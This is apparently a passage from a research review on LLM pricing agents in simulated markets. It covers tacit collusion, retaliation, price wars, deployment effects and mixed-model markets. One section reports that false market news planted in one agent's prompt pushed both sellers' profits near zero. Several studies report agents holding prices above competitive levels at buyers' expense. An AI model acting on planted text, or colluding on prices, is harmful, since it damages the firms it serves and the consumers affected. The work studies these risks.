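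Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion about Q-learning. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and reproduced the result of Calvano and colleagues, in which forcing one seller to cut its price makes the rival's price drop and then recover. The one-round cut lost money in 92 per cent of the pairs. But a forced price rise also made the rival drop its price, which is hard to explain as defending a cartel. They also calculated the best plan against each seller's partner, holding the partner's strategy fixed, and found that it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In their view, these prices stay high because the sellers never try the deviations that would raise their profit.

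Inertia could also keep prices high, even if sellers have no expectations about their rivals. In both columns of the regression table, the seller's own last price has the larger coefficient. Prices can also start far above the competitive level. In the example run from the paper's appendix, one seller opened at $3.75, and both were down to $1.80 by round 9. If sellers stop cutting prices as soon as profits look healthy, prices end up above the competitive level without either seller threatening the other. Prompt 1 may encourage this, because a model told not to undermine profitability has a reason to avoid testing whether a lower price earns more.

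Prices might also settle above the competitive level because the model is poor at finding its best price. Fish and colleagues address this mainly with the monopoly test, which shows that GPT-4 can search for the best price. But a monopolist has an easier problem, because a given price earns it the same profit every time, whereas in a duopoly that profit changes whenever the rival changes its price.

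Tran and Yu use a test closer to the real task, in which the rival stays at the monopoly price and the agent must find its best response, a price of 1.66. The gpt-oss-20b model found it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, earned only 68 per cent of the possible profit, and in many runs it copied the rival's price. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4.

Using their own prompt, Tran and Yu also multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should leave prices unchanged relative to the benchmarks. Relative prices changed in six of seven set-ups with open models, apparently because the models tended to choose particular numbers. This problem may be less serious in the original protocol, since Garra found no significant difference between the three currency scales with DeepSeek.

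Some of GPT-4's high prices look like mistakes. In the runs where prices settled above the monopoly level, both sellers would have earned more by charging less, and they didn't need prices that high to avoid a price war.

Fish and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They use "collusion" in the broad sense and call concern about price wars a contributing factor to high prices, which the implantation results support. The evidence that GPT-4 sellers punish each other is much weaker, and under Prompt 2 there is almost none. Inertia probably explains more of the price level than retaliation does, although no experiment has separated the two for GPT-4.

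No one knows why the model writes so warily about price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest it may have learned this from published antitrust cases and economics papers, including papers like their own.

### Other markets and newer models

Fish and colleagues found the same result under most of the changes they made to the market. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random from round to round and when one seller's product was better than the other's. They also found bids well below the competitive level in auctions, under one of two prompts.

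In another variation, Fish and colleagues reworded Prompt 2 to state that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices up, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. This is a weak test of impatience because the prompt gave no discount rate, and the simplest threat would fail only for a seller with a discount factor below about 0.39. The new wording did make the notes 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that the instruction to care less about the future led the model to write about it more.

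Prices can stay high even when the goods are identical and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler and colleagues report this for agents that see the raw price history and set one price every round, as Fish and colleagues' agents do. When agents instead received summaries and set prices less often, they moved towards the competitive price.

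Prices also depend on the model. DeepSeek's average price under Prompt 2 was below the competitive level, and the gpt-oss models settled only slightly above it under Prompt 1. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the Prompt 1 experiment in 21 runs with GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the average profit was 27.2, a collusion index of only 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs or between the two sellers.

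Tran and Yu found that results varied across eight runs of 100 rounds with the same model and prompt. Two pairs of sellers settled between the competitive and monopoly prices and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Another pair held a price of about 2.56, far above the monopoly level, and earned 61 per cent of the competitive profit. Two pairs settled on low prices, and two pairs' prices were still falling when the run ended. In the remaining run, one seller charged much more than the other.

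They then tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the same round of the original. A rival making a myopic best response would match roughly 40 per cent of the cut.

| Agents in Tran and Yu's tests | Price level (0 competitive, 1 monopoly) | Coefficient on rival's last price | Share of the forced cut followed |
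|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b, only the current round counts | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2, only the current round counts | 0.01 | – | 0.45 |

GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full. Its regression coefficient is almost the same as that of the gpt-oss seller whose objective covered only the current round, so the regression would not have shown the difference between them. Many of GPT-5.2's plans also contained a rule for this situation, such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

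The prospect that a rival will match a price cut can be enough to deter it. In one of the two profitable markets, both sellers charged 1.81. A seller that cut its price by 10 per cent would gain about 0.18 of a round's competitive profit if its rival did nothing, and lose about 0.24 if the rival matched the cut for one round.

To check whether GPT-5.2 was only following its written rule, Tran and Yu rebuilt that market with the same price history and notes, but changed the goal to profit in the current round. Over four forced cuts, the rival followed only 40 per cent of each cut on average, although its notes still included the rule to match them. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to match cuts for the sake of later profits, which is much closer to punishment than any behaviour found in the GPT-4 experiments. Even so, only two of the eight pairs reached a profitable high price and held it, and average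 profit across all eight was not clearly above the competitive level.

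## When do their prices fall to cost or below?

GPT-4 sellers kept their prices above the competitive level, but many other models did not. Lee and Park ran nine models in the standard market, first with two sellers and then with three (leaving out Gemma 9B). Each model played against copies of itself for 300 rounds, under two versions of the prompt. The table shows averages over both prompts.

| Model | Δ, two sellers | Profit per seller, two sellers | Δ, three sellers |
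|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 31.3 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 25.8 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 23.2 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 20.7 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 14.3 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 7.5 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 6.5 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 3.2 | −0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −10.9 | −1.57 |

The profit column converts the index back into the units of the earlier tables, where each seller earns 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. The conversion is needed because the two-seller index uses benchmark profits of 18.3 and 31.6, which don't follow from the demand formula. Single rounds score as high as 1.16, the score the true monopoly profit would get, so the mismatch seems to affect all the two-seller results. Competitive profit then scores about 0.30 instead of 0, and zero profit scores −1.38. Mistral's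 profit is therefore slightly below the competitive level even though its index is positive, and Haiku's profit is barely above that level. With three sellers the benchmarks are nearly right, and zero profit scores −0.98.

Lee and Park also plot one three-seller run for each model, using the prompt that doesn't mention the benefits of a lower price. Sonnet 4.5 reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. GPT-5's prices collapsed in a price war midway through the run, then recovered to above the competitive price. Qwen-2.5 32B's prices fell to cost. Its average score is still better than zero profit because it includes the rounds before prices reached cost. Llama's prices fell throughout and ended well below cost.

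Single runs like these can be unrepresentative. Sonnet's three runs under that prompt averaged 0.41, so if the plotted run scored close to 1, the other two averaged about 0.1. Haiku's plotted run settled just below the monopoly price, but its three runs averaged 0.02.

The commercial models did better than the open ones, which all date from 2024. Size doesn't explain the ranking among the open models, since Mistral 7B did best and, when there were two sellers, Qwen-2.5 32B did worse than both smaller Qwen-2.5 models.

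### Strategy or error?

Sellers never exit in these experiments, so selling below cost can't drive out a rival, and testing demand would take a few rounds, not 300. Llama's losses therefore look like a mistake, and the information it received made that mistake easy to make.

In Lee and Park's experiments with two sellers, Llama's prices stayed just above cost on average under the neutral prompt. When the prompt added that a lower price may attract customers, each seller lost about 23 per round, which is what they would lose if both charged 0.54 for a product that costs 1 to make. The prompts that Lee and Park print don't include the unit cost, and the only profit figure in them is a running total. That total doesn't show whether the latest round made or lost money, and an agent with early profits can lose money for some time before the total turns negative.

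In another experiment, Lee and Park (2026, *Market Signal Injection*) gave agents much more information. The prompt included the unit cost, the demand formula, and the prices and the agent's own profit from each of the last five rounds. None of the nine open models lost money on average over the final 50 rounds, with either two or three sellers. The two Llama 8B sellers earned about 8.7 each. This suggests that knowing the cost prevents sustained losses, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

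Llama 8B's results also varied a lot between batches run with the same settings and random seeds. A second batch of five runs gave an index of +0.79 (a profit of about 31 per seller) instead of −1.19, so it would be rash to conclude that the model always starts price wars.

Agents that know their cost can still price too low. Two Gemma 27B sellers ended about 2 cents above cost and earned 1.1 each. Either could have earned 7.3 by raising its price to 1.32, because some customers prefer its product, and both had the demand formula needed to work this out. The three larger Qwen-2.5 models and the 7B version also finished well below the competitive profit. These sellers kept undercutting each other long after a higher price would have earned them more.

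### False news of a price war

In that second experiment, Lee and Park gave one seller false market news. The other seller never saw the news, and demand and costs did not change. The table gives the collusion index with two sellers, where −1.95 means zero profit.

| Model | No news | "Demand is weakening" | "Rivals are slashing prices" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | −1.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −1.98 |
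| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | −0.89 (one run) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −2.00 |

Two GPT-4o sellers had been earning more than the competitive profit when one of them received a false report of price cuts. The report led to real price cuts that brought both sellers' profits almost to zero. Qwen-2.5 7B was also told explicitly that a price war was developing. Its index fell only from −1.75 to −1.94 because its prices were already close to cost.

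Neutral sentences in the same place had much weaker effects, so the content of the news mattered more than the presence of extra text. In the three models that Lee and Park tested this way, none of nine comparisons between a neutral sentence and no sentence was statistically significant.

The false report about price cuts lowered both sellers' prices, even when only one received it, because the uninformed seller cut its price in response to its rival's cuts. The uninformed seller's average price fell by 89 to 99 per cent as much as the informed seller's, depending on the model. A seller making best responses near the competitive price would match only about 42 per cent of a rival's cut.

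That difference matters a great deal when each seller reacts to the other. Suppose something leads one seller to cut its price by 1 cent. That seller's price ends up about 1.2 cents lower if both sellers follow 42 per cent of each other's changes, and about 10 cents lower if both follow 95 per cent. Close matching can therefore turn a small cut into a large fall, even though neither seller is trying to undercut the other.

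How far prices fell depended partly on the size of the model. After the report of weak demand, all five open models with 14 billion parameters or more stopped at or just above cost. The four smaller ones priced below cost, and two Llama 8B sellers lost about 23 each per round, with prices close to the program's minimum of 0.50. They did this even though the prompt stated their unit cost.

A report of weak demand might be true in a real market, so some caution would be reasonable. But a seller of these goods should not respond by pricing below the cost of production.

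### What the agent can see

Lee and Park kept the deployment the same and changed the model, while Bichler and colleagues mostly kept to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and changed how the program called it.

Their main market has identical goods. The cheapest seller gets all 1,000 units of demand, and sellers that tie for the lowest price split it. A unit costs 0.10 and buyers will pay up to 0.36, so 0.36 is the monopoly price. The price grid has 21 levels, 0.013 apart. With two sellers, both charging the same price is an equilibrium at 0.100, 0.113 or 0.126. At 0.126, two steps above cost, a seller that undercuts by one step doubles its sales but halves its margin, so its profit stays the same.

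Conventional learning algorithms usually end up in this competitive range. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in all 28 combinations, including each with itself, and 25 pairs were in that range after ten million rounds. A tiny price cut wins every customer in this market, which seems to be the simplest market that a language model could disrupt.

Two deployments of Gemini gave opposite results in it:

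- The full-history agent sees both sellers' prices in each of the last 100 rounds and names one price every round, much like the agents of Fish and colleagues.
- The summary agent sees a table of how its own prices have performed, with no rival prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gives a new probability for each of the 21 prices.

Two full-history agents kept prices high, leaving buyers 15 per cent of the total gains from trade, which implies an average market price of about 0.32. Two summary agents quickly cut prices from their high starting level, and buyers kept 95 per cent of the gains, which implies a price of about 0.11. Total demand is the same at every price up to 0.36, so the lower prices shifted gains from sellers to buyers without changing the total.

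The prompt does not explain the difference. The summary agent that acts every 50 rounds used Prompt 1, which led to GPT-4's highest prices, but the agent's prices still fell to the competitive range.

Bichler and colleagues changed each part of the deployment separately, in the standard market with differentiated goods, to find out which part mattered. They measured the results with an index based on prices, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly.

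| Change to the full-history agent | Effect on the price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 to 1.01 across five runs |
| Output restricted to a grid, or given as probabilities | stays at the monopoly level |
| History limited to 5 rounds | no fall |
| Rival's price hidden | roughly halves |
| History summarised | roughly halves |
| Full 50-round summary deployment | falls to 0.13 |

The fall in prices comes mainly from what the agent sees, and asking for probabilities instead of one price makes little difference by itself. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because each change was tested in only five runs and the runs with hidden prices or summaries varied widely.

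The agents' notes fit this explanation. In the standard market, 26 per cent of the full-history agents' notes mentioned a price war. When the agents received summaries without rival prices, none of their notes did. An agent that sees its rival's price can attribute lost sales to a price cut and consider how the rival will react. A summary agent sees only that its product stopped selling at a certain price, so the obvious lesson is to charge less.

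This can't fully explain the falling prices, since Lee and Park's agents all saw their rivals' last prices, and most of the open models still ended far below the competitive profit. Nobody has yet run a wide range of models through the same set of deployments, which would show how much the model and the deployment each contribute.

### A search that leans downwards

Bichler and colleagues then built a simple algorithm that imitates the 25-round summary agent in the market with identical goods. They call it downward-biased belief search. It numbers the prices from 0, which is cost, to 20, which is the monopoly price, and gives price $k$ the score

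$$S_k = v_k-\beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k-\beta_{\text{loc}}\max(k-m,0).$$

Here $v_k$ is a running average of the profit from price $k$, as a share of monopoly profit. The latest result gets 82 per cent of the weight. $\phi_k$ is a similar average of how often the agent sold nothing at that price, and $m$ is the price the agent used most in the last block of rounds. The last term penalises prices above $m$ but not prices below it.

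Bichler and colleagues fitted the two penalties to the agent's recorded choices. The penalty for failure, $\beta_{\text{fail}}$, was close to zero, at 0.018. The penalty for going above the usual price, $\beta_{\text{loc}}$, was 0.096 per step. That is large, because selling to the whole market at a price one step higher adds only 0.05 to the profit score.

Suppose the agent mostly charges price 10 and wins the whole market, which gives that price a score of 0.50. If price 11 also won the whole market when the agent last tried it, it would earn 0.55 but score only 0.454, so the algorithm still ranks price 10 higher. The rival then cuts its price to 9. Price 9 now only ties, which earns the agent 0.225, and every higher price sells nothing. The first time the agent charges 10 and fails to sell, the running average for that price drops from 0.50 to about 0.09. The averages for 11 and above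 fall in the same way when the agent tries them. Once it has tried all the prices from 8 upwards, price 8 has the highest score, about 0.40, because it still wins the whole market.

The algorithm turns the scores into probabilities that are highest for the highest-scoring prices. It adds some probability to the four prices just above $m$, so that it can test whether a higher price would sell. Finally, it mixes the result with the agent's own recent prices, which get 55 to 60 per cent of the weight. Without this last step, the algorithm's prices fell further than the real agent's did.

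To test the imitation, Bichler and colleagues let it replace Gemini in 70 simulated markets that they had not used for fitting. Its average price late in the run differed from Gemini's by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half steps on the price grid, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the competing decision rules. The imitation therefore describes the summary agent's behaviour in this market well, but that isn't evidence that Gemini performs these calculations internally. The researchers also added the inertia only after seeing that the first version undercut too much.

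A firm could have good reason to use an agent that searches this way. Against each of four conventional learning algorithms, the 25-round summary agent earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, because it learned to charge a little less while its rival was still experimenting with high prices. But if both firms adopt the agent, their prices end up near cost.

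### Anchor-and-harvest

When a full-history agent competed with a summary agent, Bichler and colleagues found a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, rather than prices settling halfway between the two earlier outcomes. One seller posts a high price, or keeps returning to one, and the other takes customers by charging slightly less. The high-priced seller sometimes undercuts too, to win customers back, before raising its price again.

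In these markets the summary agent chose new probabilities every round. In one run, both agents could see each other's prices. After about 45 unstable rounds, the full-history agent moved to the maximum price of 0.36 and charged it in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time. The agents split the market when they tied, and the summary agent took all of it when it charged less, so it earned 66 per cent of the profit. Buyers paid almost the monopoly price throughout.

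In a second run, the summary agent could not see its rival's price. It still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the full-history agent priced near the top of the range for long periods. This time prices cycled, as the full-history agent repeatedly raised its price, lost its customers and cut its price to win some back. The average market price over the last 100 rounds was 0.26, and the summary agent earned 71 per cent of the profit.

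These cycles resemble those Maskin and Tirole derived, in which each firm wants the other to raise its price first. Here one agent repeatedly raised its price first, and its rival made most of the money. Hiding the rival's price had roughly halved the price index when two identical agents competed, but in this market it left prices far above cost. Whether a deployment lowers prices therefore depends on the opponent.

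The agent that posts the high price doesn't always lose out. Bichler and colleagues also paired a full-history agent with one that named a single price and saw only a summary of past rounds. When rival prices were visible, the Gemini agent with the summary took 86 per cent of the profit. When both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and reasoned before answering, the full-history agent took 96 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the two Terra agents charged the maximum price and split the profit equally.

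High prices can also collapse if a rival undercuts persistently. One full-history agent faced coin betting, a learning algorithm that uses its rival's observed price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two steps below the agent and earned 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. When the agent instead faced a simple rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell, both prices rose together and reached the maximum by round 21.

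The results for markets with different language model agents and the two matches against algorithms just described all come from single runs, so they show that these patterns can occur, but not how often.

### Retaliation without forgiveness

In the anchor-and-harvest runs, an agent kept trying to restore the high price after a cut. An agent that never tried this could turn one cut into a permanent price war.

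Researchers usually study this kind of retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The standard pricing market has the same structure if each seller can charge only 1.92 or 1.47. Each earns 33.7 if both charge 1.92 and 22.3 if both charge 1.47. If only one charges 1.47, it earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8.

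In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against various partners. When one partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round. It started cooperating again when told in the prompt that the other player might make mistakes, so its continued defection depended on how it interpreted the partner's defection.

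In theory, sellers can keep prices high by threatening to retaliate against price cuts. Permanent retaliation is the harshest such threat, and it works well as long as nobody cuts a price, but language models sometimes choose odd prices. If one seller cuts its price by mistake in round 10 of a 300-round market and both then charge 1.47 in every later round, each loses about 3,300, or a third of what it would have earned at the monopoly price, while their customers gain more than the sellers lose.

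Newer models seem more willing to end a price war, at least in pricing experiments. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 planned in its notes to match a price cut without going lower. In Lee and Park's two-seller market, nearly 99 per cent of Haiku 4.5's rounds under the neutral prompt had a positive index. Some rounds went very badly, and in the worst, the sellers lost so much that at least one must have charged 0.23 or less. Lee and Park attribute these bad rounds to occasional price wars that ended quickly.

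Raising the price again helps only if the rival follows. In one of Bichler and colleagues' single runs, a full-history Gemini agent and a conventional learning algorithm had driven each other down to the lowest prices on the grid. The agent then raised its price to the maximum and held it there for 45 rounds, while its rival kept charging less and got all the customers.

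## What changes when the sellers differ or multiply?

In most experiments so far, copies of one language model competed under the same instructions. Real competitors are likely to buy software from different vendors and give it different goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that sellers who differ in these ways often fail to keep prices high. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put up to four different models in one market and found that mixing them did not reliably reduce the sellers' profits. The two studies conflict less than these conclusions suggest, partly because the first measures prices and the second mainly measures profits.

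### Why the less patient seller sets the limit

Keppo and colleagues start from the patience condition described earlier, which each seller has to meet. The less patient seller therefore determines whether a high price can last. That seller's patience also limits how high the price can go, because undercutting earns more when the rival charges more. In the standard market, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could hold the monopoly price of 1.92. If one of them has a discount factor of 0.2, the highest price that the threat of retaliation can sustain is about 1.73. If one cares only about the current round, the threat can't sustain any price above the competitive price of 1.47.

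Unequal data matters because a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't notice. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the rival notices a cut, and $\pi^c$ the profit when both sellers charge the high price. A seller then holds its price if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^c}{\pi^D-\pi^c+\rho\,(\pi^c-\pi^N)}.$$

When $\rho$ is 1, this is the earlier patience condition. As $\rho$ falls, the seller needs more patience, and when $\rho$ is zero, no amount is enough. The better-informed seller has more reason to cheat, because its rival may not notice the price cut.

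This effect is weak unless price cuts almost always go unnoticed. With a discount factor of 0.95, sellers can hold the monopoly price even if each cut has only a 4 per cent chance of being noticed. A seller that can't see its rival's price can also watch its own sales for signs of a cut. If the rival makes its most profitable cut from the monopoly price, the other seller's share of potential buyers drops from about 37 to 22 per cent. The theory therefore explains why unequal data might lower prices, but it doesn't imply that the agents in the experiments had to fail to collude.

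### Pairs of unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the standard market with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave each agent its unit cost, a discount factor, its previous strategy and up to 100 rounds of history. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each row of the table shows the average of ten runs.

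| Pair of sellers | Average price | Lift over competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-horizon agents (discount factor 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents (0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient and short-horizon | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees rival prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning, no further learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
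| 32B model and 14B model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences in patience and data lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues regard the remaining 10 per cent in the patient and short-horizon pair as weakened collusion. A simpler explanation, which needs no threats, is that the patient seller expects its rival to follow its price. If the short-horizon seller always makes its best response, the logit formula implies that the patient seller does best to charge about 1.63, which leads its rival to charge about 1.54. The patient seller then earns 23.7, slightly more than the competitive profit of 22.3, and its rival earns 29. In the run that Keppo and colleagues plot, the patient agent settled at 1.65, close to the calculated price, and the short-horizon agent settled at 1.60.

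The result was similar when the sellers had unequal data. In the plotted run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. Its better-informed rival tried 1.65 in round 7, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. At those final prices, the logit formula gives profits per round of about 27.7 for the informed seller and 24.8 for the other, both higher than under competition.

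The Q-learning results are harder to interpret. These pairs never met the 5 per cent criterion, and their figures use the lower of the two final prices, which understates the average. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning seller could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But they had trained the Q-learning seller against another Q-learning seller, and Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers trained this way do badly against any unfamiliar opponent.

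Bichler and colleagues found that pairing different conventional algorithms can raise or lower prices. In their market with identical goods, two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices near the maximum, but UCB reached competitive prices against five of six other algorithms. PPO and weighted fictitious play each drove prices down when playing against a copy of itself, but when they played each other, prices stayed nearly halfway between cost and the maximum.

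Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered the price in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, though the pair took 458 rounds to meet the criterion instead of 195. They describe the 32B model as the leader because, in the plotted run, it kept its price steadier and the 14B model gradually moved towards it. But the 32B model charged less, averaging 1.82 against 1.89 over the first 344 rounds. It later settled around 1.75, while the 14B model stayed near 1.80. At those final prices, the 32B model would earn about 34 per round and the 14B model about 30.

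Keppo and colleagues also repeated the patience and data experiments with GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent had a short horizon and to 2.09 when one had less data, so differences between the sellers again benefited buyers. They also brought the sellers' profits closer to the monopoly level, because prices had been too high to maximize profit. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 24 at 2.31, 33 at 2.00 and 32 at 2.09.

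### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran the same patient DeepSeek agents in groups of three, four and five. They report price lifts of 36, 11 and 3 per cent, all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the table also gives the lift over the competitive price for each group size. Buyers' gain is in the same units as before, with 100 potential buyers.

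| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price | Reported lift | Lift over own benchmark | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 42 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 35 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 73 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 90 |

Measured against the right benchmarks, four sellers keep prices up by about the same percentage as two do. Five sellers still price well above the competitive level, and their true average is higher than the reported figure, which is again the lowest final price in each run. Keppo and colleagues find that prices fall from three sellers to five without returning to the competitive level, yet they conclude that a larger number of sellers breaks up collusion.

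Three sellers charged more than two partly because the monopoly price is higher with three products on sale. Buyers are less likely to leave without buying anything, so a cartel would charge $2.00 instead of $1.92. That accounts for at most 8 cents of the 20-cent rise. The rest may be because $2.00 is a round number that sellers can easily settle on without communicating. One agent wrote that $2.00 was the best price because it matched what its competitors charged. The rule for ending runs may also have contributed. Runs with three sellers met it after 208 rounds on average, so a market that settled early on $2.00 had little time to move away from that price. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

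Adding a third seller left buyers worse off. They had one more product to choose from, but the higher price cost them more than the extra choice was worth.

Prices seem to have fallen with four and five sellers because the agents struggled to agree on a price without talking and to trust every rival to keep to it. With five sellers, the agents' explanations often expressed worry about being undercut. A lack of patience doesn't explain the fall. A seller gains more by undercutting several rivals than by undercutting one, so the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 with three, four and five. The prompt set the discount factor at 0.95, far above all of these.

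Adding a third seller can reduce collusion. All three commercial models in Lee and Park's experiments had lower collusion indices with three sellers than with two. But how a model is deployed can matter more than the number of sellers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 in Lee and Park's three-seller markets, where it saw one round of past prices, and 0.79 in Lee's four-seller markets.

### Four models from four companies

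In Lee's experiment, four firms sold differentiated goods, with the same cost and demand settings as in the standard market. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, all cheap models with reasoning at its lowest setting. The prompt was a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' Prompt 1. It included the unit cost, a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes the agent had written in the previous round.

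Lee tested all 11 compositions in which four sellers all use the same model, split evenly between two models, or each use a different model. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds of each run. A run counts as settled if sellers changed prices noticeably in at most five of those rounds. The buyers' index is 0 if buyers do as badly as under a monopoly and 1 if they do as well as under competition.

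| All four sellers use | Average opening price | Average final price | Δ | Buyers' index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 of 20 |

Gemini holds prices up more than the other models do. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and usually lowered its price from there, but stopped at a higher level than the other models did. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the price settled at 3.00. In those runs, each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Claude always opened at 2.50 and lowered its price along with its rivals for about 30 rounds before it also stopped.

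DeepSeek undercut its rivals the most. During the first 30 rounds, it cut its price after 63 per cent of new undercuts by a rival, and 68 per cent of its notes mentioned undercutting. GPT planned to stay near the other sellers' prices without calculating profit, so prices in its markets drifted towards those of whichever seller had moved last. Most GPT-only runs ended well above the monopoly price. Their low index therefore reflects customers lost to high prices, and buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel.

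These high prices don't depend on strong retaliation. After round 30, Gemini cut its price following only 22 per cent of new undercuts, and Claude did so following 18 per cent, so a seller could usually have charged slightly less than either and kept the extra customers. Inertia probably explained much of GPT-4's high pricing, and it seems at least as important here.

The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it.

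| Models in the market | Average price | Same-model average | Δ | Same-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
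| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Lee concludes from the profit index that mixing models raises collusion when the market contains Gemini and tends to lower it otherwise. The evidence for individual mixtures is weak because none of the seven differences remains significant on the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, where the result was almost the same in two separate batches of runs and remained significant on a second test after correction.

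The average price was lower in all seven mixed markets than in the corresponding same-model markets. In mixed markets that included Gemini, profits could rise while prices fell, because prices in some Gemini-only markets had been stuck far above the monopoly price. The same effect occurred in the GPT-5-mini pairs.

Two of those price differences are small, and the four runs stuck at 3.00 account for them. Without those runs, the average Gemini-only price is about 2.11, and mixing Gemini with DeepSeek barely changes the average. The effect on buyers also depends on what the mixed market replaces. If two of four DeepSeek sellers switch to Gemini, the average price rises from 1.51 to 1.82.

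### Who collects the profit

The model that keeps the price up doesn't earn the most from it. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini met DeepSeek, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. By charging 6 cents less, each DeepSeek seller gained a profit advantage equal to 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and Gemini seldom cut its price to win the customers back. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, while Gemini was again third and GPT last.

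Lee relates this to older theories of price leadership, in which the leader gives up sales to keep the price high and its followers sell more at nearly the same price. Leading can still be profitable, as Gemini's own index against DeepSeek was 0.59, while sellers in the DeepSeek-only market averaged 0.24. A firm using Gemini would earn more by undercutting only if another seller kept the price up.

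In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found a similar division in markets where firms choose quantities. Larger firms held their output down, which raised the price for everyone, while small firms produced about as much as they would under competition, or more. When the researchers replaced the agents of the few largest firms with agents that always made a best response, prices returned to the competitive level.

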